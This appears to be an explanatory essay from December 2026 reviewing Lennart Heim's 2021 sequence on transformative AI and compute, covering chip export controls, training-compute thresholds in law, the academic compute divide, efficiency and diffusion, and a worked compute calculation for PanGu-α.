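As of December 2026, US companies may not ship Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. They may sell H200s under licence, with the government taking 25% of the sales. Large-scale remote access needs a licence, and data centres that already provided it have 90 days from 19 November to get one. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the US. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

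Heim was right about the direction of policy, but these controls don't do what he proposed. They depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on how careful it is. They bar even cautious Chinese developers from buying Blackwells but let American developers buy as many as they can afford, however reckless they are.

Enforcement has also been much weaker than the four properties might suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so building that much capacity would cost about $57 billion. Hardware on this scale is detectable in principle, but somebody has to look for it and act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed,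 a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. Commerce blacklisted the company in late November, after the reports came out.

The value of the controls depends partly on how China responds. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of US compute to Chinese firms' compute in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms rent US chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the US stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

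| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the US a larger lead in both columns, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner. If he is right, the choice is between loose controls with slow growth in Chinese chip production and strict controls with fast growth, and the US has a fivefold lead either way. Others point out that China was already working towards independence in chips before October 2022, in which case the controls do little to reduce the US lead. The estimates can't be used to resolve this disagreement because China's level of success in making chips is an input to them.

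### Compute thresholds

Governments have also used compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster, running at a third of its top speed, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 35 days. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had crossed the higher threshold as of February 2024, but one appeared to have crossed the biological one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

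Other laws still use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's threshold is ten times the EU's. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows that much in about a year and a half.

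Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a high-level proxy for capability, and warn that cheap improvements after training could change what a model can do.

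Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this type of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy and should not alone determine which safety measures a model needs. They want to use it as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before they train a model and outsiders can verify it. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure risk more directly, but developers can't run them until the model exists.

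This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a much weaker one for keeping any particular number. Suppose a certain level of performance took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the same performance would take only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, which is below both laws' thresholds. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, it would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push more and more models over both. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to cover the largest models of the day, which means raising the threshold over time, or every model above some level of ability, which means lowering it.

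### Public research and the compute divide

Heim also predicted that within the decade publicly funded AI groups would spend their money more like high-energy physicists, with a large share going to equipment. He thought they could not compete with industry otherwise. He cited earlier work by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed on a "compute divide" that separates companies and elite universities from everyone else.

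The compute divide between private companies and academics has grown. By early 2024 companies held most AI compute, and Sastry and colleagues report that academics had received a far smaller share of the growth. They cite this divide as one reason professors move to industry, which leaves fewer people to train new researchers or check companies' claims about their models.

Governments have responded by building shared facilities, including the National AI Research Resource in the US, a similar programme in Britain and the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers. This is closer to high-energy physics than what Heim described, since physicists also share a few expensive machines. But the sums are small compared with industry spending. Japan spent nearly $1 billion on its supercomputer Fugaku, mostly for science other than AI. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends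 that much on compute and infrastructure in about nine days.

Public groups have thus fallen behind in training the largest models, as Heim warned they might. They can still study models released by others, which takes far less compute. Governments that want these groups to do more can either buy them time on commercial clouds or build public machines. Cloud credits are quicker to hand out, but they strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market.

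### Efficiency and the spread of capabilities

If training gets cheaper every year, controlling the largest clusters may only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown examine this objection in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone gets more performance for the same money.

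Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, an equally good model would cost $3.7 million to train, even if chips got no cheaper, so more developers could build one. A developer who still spent $100 million would get 27 times as much effective compute as before and could use it to build models with new capabilities.

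Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments can then concentrate their oversight on a few companies and use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences against it. This approach depends on having enough time to prepare and on the leading developers telling someone what they have found. Heim was already looking beyond compute governance when Wiblin and Harris (2023) published an interview with him titled *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

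There may not be much time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

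A three-month gap weakens the hope that controls on the leading developers will keep a capability scarce, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. At a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, the compute needed falls by only about a quarter in three months. A developer with a sixth of the leaders' training compute would need more than a year and a half of such progress to catch up. If Moonshot has much less compute than its American rivals, something else must be closing the gap, possibly distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Ergo's position also suggests that the gap reflects more than access to chips, because Amazon has plenty of them. Raschka's comparison leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released.

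Other evidence suggests that access to chips constrains the makers of these models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Its rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation had already delayed it, and one source thought the new US rule could push it into 2027. These accounts are anonymous, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage. Z.ai has meanwhile released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches others three or four times as large, an example of the access effect.

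### Running models that others have trained

Controls on training do little about a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters takes up 750 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. The November rule's limit for remote access is equivalent to almost a hundred such servers. Heim saw this problem in 2021, and it remains the hardest objection for compute governance to answer. Controls on the weights themselves would help against theft, but the US has just dropped its rule on them, and they can't recall a model that is already public.

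Compute still limits how many copies of a model someone can run and how long each can work on a problem. Heim has relied increasingly on this point. In a May 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that America's more important advantage was its total compute. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he agreed that models that think for minutes or hours strengthen the case for export controls, because countries will need far more chips to use them widely.

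He also drew on the experience of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models led many to conclude in early 2025 that the controls had failed. In testimony to the House committee on China, Dmitri Alperovitch cites Heim's commentary from that January when reporting what DeepSeek's founder had said. According to the founder, the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips, and it needed twice as much computing power as foreign competitors to get the same results.

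The argument from scale applies to harms that require many copies of a model, such as a cyberattack on thousands of companies at once, and to economic and military competition between countries. Limiting scale does not protect against someone who needs only a few good answers, for instance on how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Heim expects the line between training and use to blur as well, since developers already use trained models to produce data and feedback for new ones. A Chinese company that rents chips to serve its customers could use the same chips to improve its next model, so restricting one activity also restricts the other. Thresholds based on training compute become harder to apply too, because regulators have to decide how much of the compute used to produce data and feedback counts as training.

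## How newcomers have used the sequence and how to read it now

Heim himself was the first person to enter compute governance through the sequence. He later published with Sevilla and others at Epoch AI, and by 2023 he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, where he led work on compute governance, according to his Lawfare author page, *Lennart Heim*. From January 2024 to December 2025 he was an associate information scientist at RAND. He also led compute research in its Technology and Security Policy Center and was a professor at its graduate school, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists him as an adjunct fellow, though the biography on that page still places him at RAND. The page features papers on outside reviews of AI companies' safety frameworks and on sharing the benefits of AI between countries, so his interests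 now extend well beyond chips.

Heim also practised forecasting. In the RAND interview *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he describes attending a workshop where people estimated things like the number of cows on the planet, then joining a public forecasting platform and meeting a group every two weeks to work on forecasts. He says that when he looks at a trend, he asks whether it is linear or exponential, because if it is exponential, it is time to alert policymakers.

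Heim's career is weak evidence that the same route works for other people. He already had a degree in electrical engineering and research experience with AI hardware, and the fellowship gave him two mentors. His timing was also lucky, because the United States imposed its chip controls on China a year after he published. Fellows who spent a summer on a similar survey and then did something else don't get profiled. Heim also spent 300 hours researching and writing the sequence, which probably taught him far more than someone else would learn from reading it in a weekend.

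The field was also so small that one competent newcomer would get noticed. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career guide from a nonprofit that advises people on socially useful careers, estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 10 to 20 people worked full-time on compute governance, and another 3 to 12 on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. The guide's author reached these rough numbers by asking around and counting acquaintances, and included only people whose main concern was existential risk.

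### The reading list

Heim's separate *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* runs to 21 pages and sorts the readings into five groups: why compute matters for AI, how companies produce and use chips, how to govern compute, how to forecast transformative AI from compute, and everything else, from books and podcasts to career advice. Konstantin Pilz, his co-author on the paper about compute efficiency, helped with the list and wrote summaries. Heim says he does not mean people to read all of it in order. He last updated it properly in November 2023, with minor changes in 2024, and parts of it are unfinished. For instance, the section on what hardware companies could do for safety contains only the word "soon".

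The list also shows which parts of the sequence Heim still thought useful two years later. He recommends Part 2, on forecasting, and Section 6 of Part 3, where he argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. He also links to the notes on metrics in Part 4 as a warning about hardware benchmarks. He leaves out Part 1 and instead sends people to the 2022 study of training compute he co-wrote with Sevilla and to "AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter", a 2020 report by Saif Khan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He had already recommended Khan's report in Part 1 to anyone who wanted an introduction to chips.

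The most valuable things in the list are probably Heim's short warnings about individual papers, because a newcomer could not easily learn of these problems from the papers alone. For example, he disagrees with the exact numbers in Thompson and colleagues' paper on the limits of deep learning but thinks its main message holds. He also notes that Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser assumed a constant price of compute and the old doubling time of 3.4 months in their 2022 forecast.

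### Who recommends them, and what readers found

Advice on the EA Forum about talent gaps in AI governance has pointed people interested in compute to both the sequence and the list. Heim had given feedback on parts of that advice, so it is hardly an independent endorsement. 80,000 Hours put the list among its four top recommendations for people considering a career in AI hardware, but left out the sequence. Of the other three recommendations, Heim co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry and was the guest in the interview with Wiblin and Harris.

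Outside these circles, the host of the podcast ChinaTalk called the list a "fantastic AI compute syllabus primer" in 2023, after spending several weeks obsessed with it before interviewing Heim. This is better evidence than a recommendation because the host used the list to prepare for the interview. Chris Miller, whose book *Chip War* is on the list, co-hosted the episode.

Readers who commented on the sequence had more mixed experiences, as the complaints about Part 1's lack of novelty and its notation show. A reader of Part 4 called it a useful overview for a project on compute metrics, and also caught an error. A footnote in *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the on-board memory bandwidth of Nvidia's A100 as 2 gigabytes per second, when it should be 2 terabytes, and the speed of the fastest link between two A100s as 600 gigabytes per second. Together, these figures imply that a chip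 exchanges data with its neighbour 300 times faster than it reads its own memory. It actually reads its own memory about three times faster, which is what Heim was trying to show.

Nobody seems to have studied whether reading the sequence or the list helped people enter the field or do better work in it. It is also unclear whether any current course assigns the sequence. The only course reading Heim mentions in the RAND interview is "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", for his own class on AI governance.

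### What became of Heim's research questions

Newcomers often look for a question to work on, and Appendix A in Part 4 of *Transformative AI and Compute* lists dozens. Heim starred the questions he considered more important, but he warned that the list was "not a research agenda or anything close to it", only a record of things he had become curious about. Researchers have since made a lot of progress on some of these questions, so a newcomer who picks one from the 2021 text could easily repeat finished work.

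One starred question was how much of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and how much from better hardware. Two studies from 2023, which Heim summarises in the reading list, are enough for a rough answer. Ben Cottier found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown about tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the performance of AI hardware doubled every 2.3 years, which is 1.35-fold a year. If chip prices stayed the same, the two multiply:

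3.2 × 1.35 ≈ 4.3-fold growth in training compute a year

This falls within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 5. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost four-fifths of it, or more if chips became more expensive. The hardware doubling time of 2.3 years is slightly slower than the two years of Moore's law, whereas Heim had guessed that hardware was improving faster than the law.

Heim also asked which metrics best describe hardware performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years, which is a good reason to distrust peak FLOP/s. Over ten years, the chips' arithmetic would become about 20 times faster, but their memory only about 5 times faster. A program that spends its time waiting for memory would therefore speed up only about a quarter as much as peak FLOP/s suggests.

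Heim recommended timing standard workloads instead, and took the timings from results that manufacturers submit to the industry group MLCommons. He put them in a spreadsheet and invited others to analyse them, though the data went back only to 2017. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents also measures useful work, but for inference instead of training. No single metric suits every purpose, so this question can be answered decently only for a given type of workload.

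Heim's question about which new kinds of computer to monitor is still open. He named in-memory computing, which performs calculations where the data is stored, as well as optical computing and chips stacked in three dimensions. Stacking is furthest along, since Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use stacked memory. The others have not displaced ordinary digital chips, and Heim did not expect non-digital computers to matter much for AI before the 2030s. *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware* (Wahl, 2026) is a better starting point for following the subject than Heim's 2021 list of startups. It describes a survey that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has maintained since 2018 to help researchers and the US government decide which hardware to buy.

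The last visible star is next to a question about feedback loops, in which AI helps to design the chips that run AI. Heim cited a 2021 paper by Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google, which used machine learning to arrange the components of a chip. AI now does much more than that. *This is how AI should be used* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI used AI in designing its Jalapeño chip and developed it in half the typical time. To complete the feedback loop, the resulting chips must speed up AI enough to make the next design faster still, and factories have to manufacture each generation in between. An engineer could now usefully study how much the loop speeds up overall.

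Some questions Heim did not star turned out to matter more for policy. He wondered whether someone could turn off hardware remotely or build in a self-destruct mechanism. By 2024 his reading list had a section on such mechanisms. It includes a RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on how these mechanisms could support export controls and how attackers might defeat them, and a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit that Heim considers one of the most thorough. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would regularly record a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors could later use these fingerprints to check a developer's account of how it trained the model.

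### What to read in December 2026

A reader with an hour will get the most from Section 6 of Part 3 and the discussion of effective compute in Part 2, which contain most of the reasoning that has lasted. The rest works better as reference. Export rules change so often that readers will need to check them separately. The most recent change was the November rule on remote access, which PBS News covered in *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026).

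| Text | Still useful | Out of date or wrong | Read instead or next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Amounts of compute versus rates; logic, memory and interconnect | The trend stops in 2021; the explanation of why training needs so much compute | Khan on AI chips; Epoch AI's current data |
| Part 2 | Effective compute as hardware × spending × algorithms | The forecast for the 2050s; slow algorithmic progress | *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* |
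| Part 3 | Why large clusters are easier to watch than data or ideas | Older than the chip controls and compute thresholds; little about the dangers | Sastry and colleagues, then the current rules |
| Part 4 | Why peak speed misleads; number formats | The A100's memory bandwidth; the startups; several of the questions | Hobbhahn and colleagues; the survey that Wahl describes |
| Reading list | Summaries of older papers and warnings about them | Almost nothing after 2023 | Epoch AI for data; ChinaTalk for export controls |

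Working through a calculation tests understanding better than more reading does, and Appendix A contains a good one. Heim noticed that PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from 2021, had more parameters than GPT-3 (207 billion against 175 billion) but used much less training compute, about 5.83 × 10²² FLOP. He asked why its developers had stopped there and whether more training would have improved it.

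The formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, also works backwards:

tokens = 5.83 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 207 billion) ≈ 47 billion

PanGu-α therefore saw about 0.2 tokens for each parameter, and GPT-3 about 1.7. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, in a paper that is also on Heim's reading list, found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best results at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. So more training would very probably have helped. The same finding gives the size of model that the developers should have trained with the compute they had. If there are 20 tokens for every parameter, then:

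compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

Dividing 5.83 × 10²² by 120 and taking the square root gives about 22 billion parameters, with 440 billion tokens of text, as the best use of the compute. That model would have been about a ninth as large as the one the developers trained, with nine times as much text. The calculation doesn't show why the developers stopped, since they may have run out of good Chinese text or computing time.

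Readers can extend the exercise to the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a model of PanGu-α's size would reach with about 8 trillion training tokens. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. The compute for reinforcement learning also has to be estimated separately and added.

An engineer moving into policy will find this easy and can skim Part 1. Engineers usually don't know how governments write and enforce rules, and the sequence teaches almost none of that. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with hardware expertise apply for policy fellowships or research posts, or advise policy researchers while keeping their jobs. It expected demand to shift at some point from inventing ways to govern compute to working out the details of specific policies. Several laws and export rules now in force need that detailed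 work. An engineer could, for instance, look for ways a company might stay just below the limit on remote access to chips. 80,000 Hours also warns that this work can do harm, for example by raising tensions between countries or by improving chips and so speeding up AI.

People who come from policy often lack a hardware background, and reading will only partly make up for it. 80,000 Hours says the expertise most in demand comes from years of studying or working with hardware, and it is unsure whether people without any such background should make hardware their focus. But a policy analyst can avoid basic mistakes without knowing how to design chips. For example, the first few pages of Part 1 are enough to see that the cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order wasn't a million times stricter than the model threshold, because the first was a rate (10²⁰ operations per second) and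 the second was a total (10²⁶ operations).
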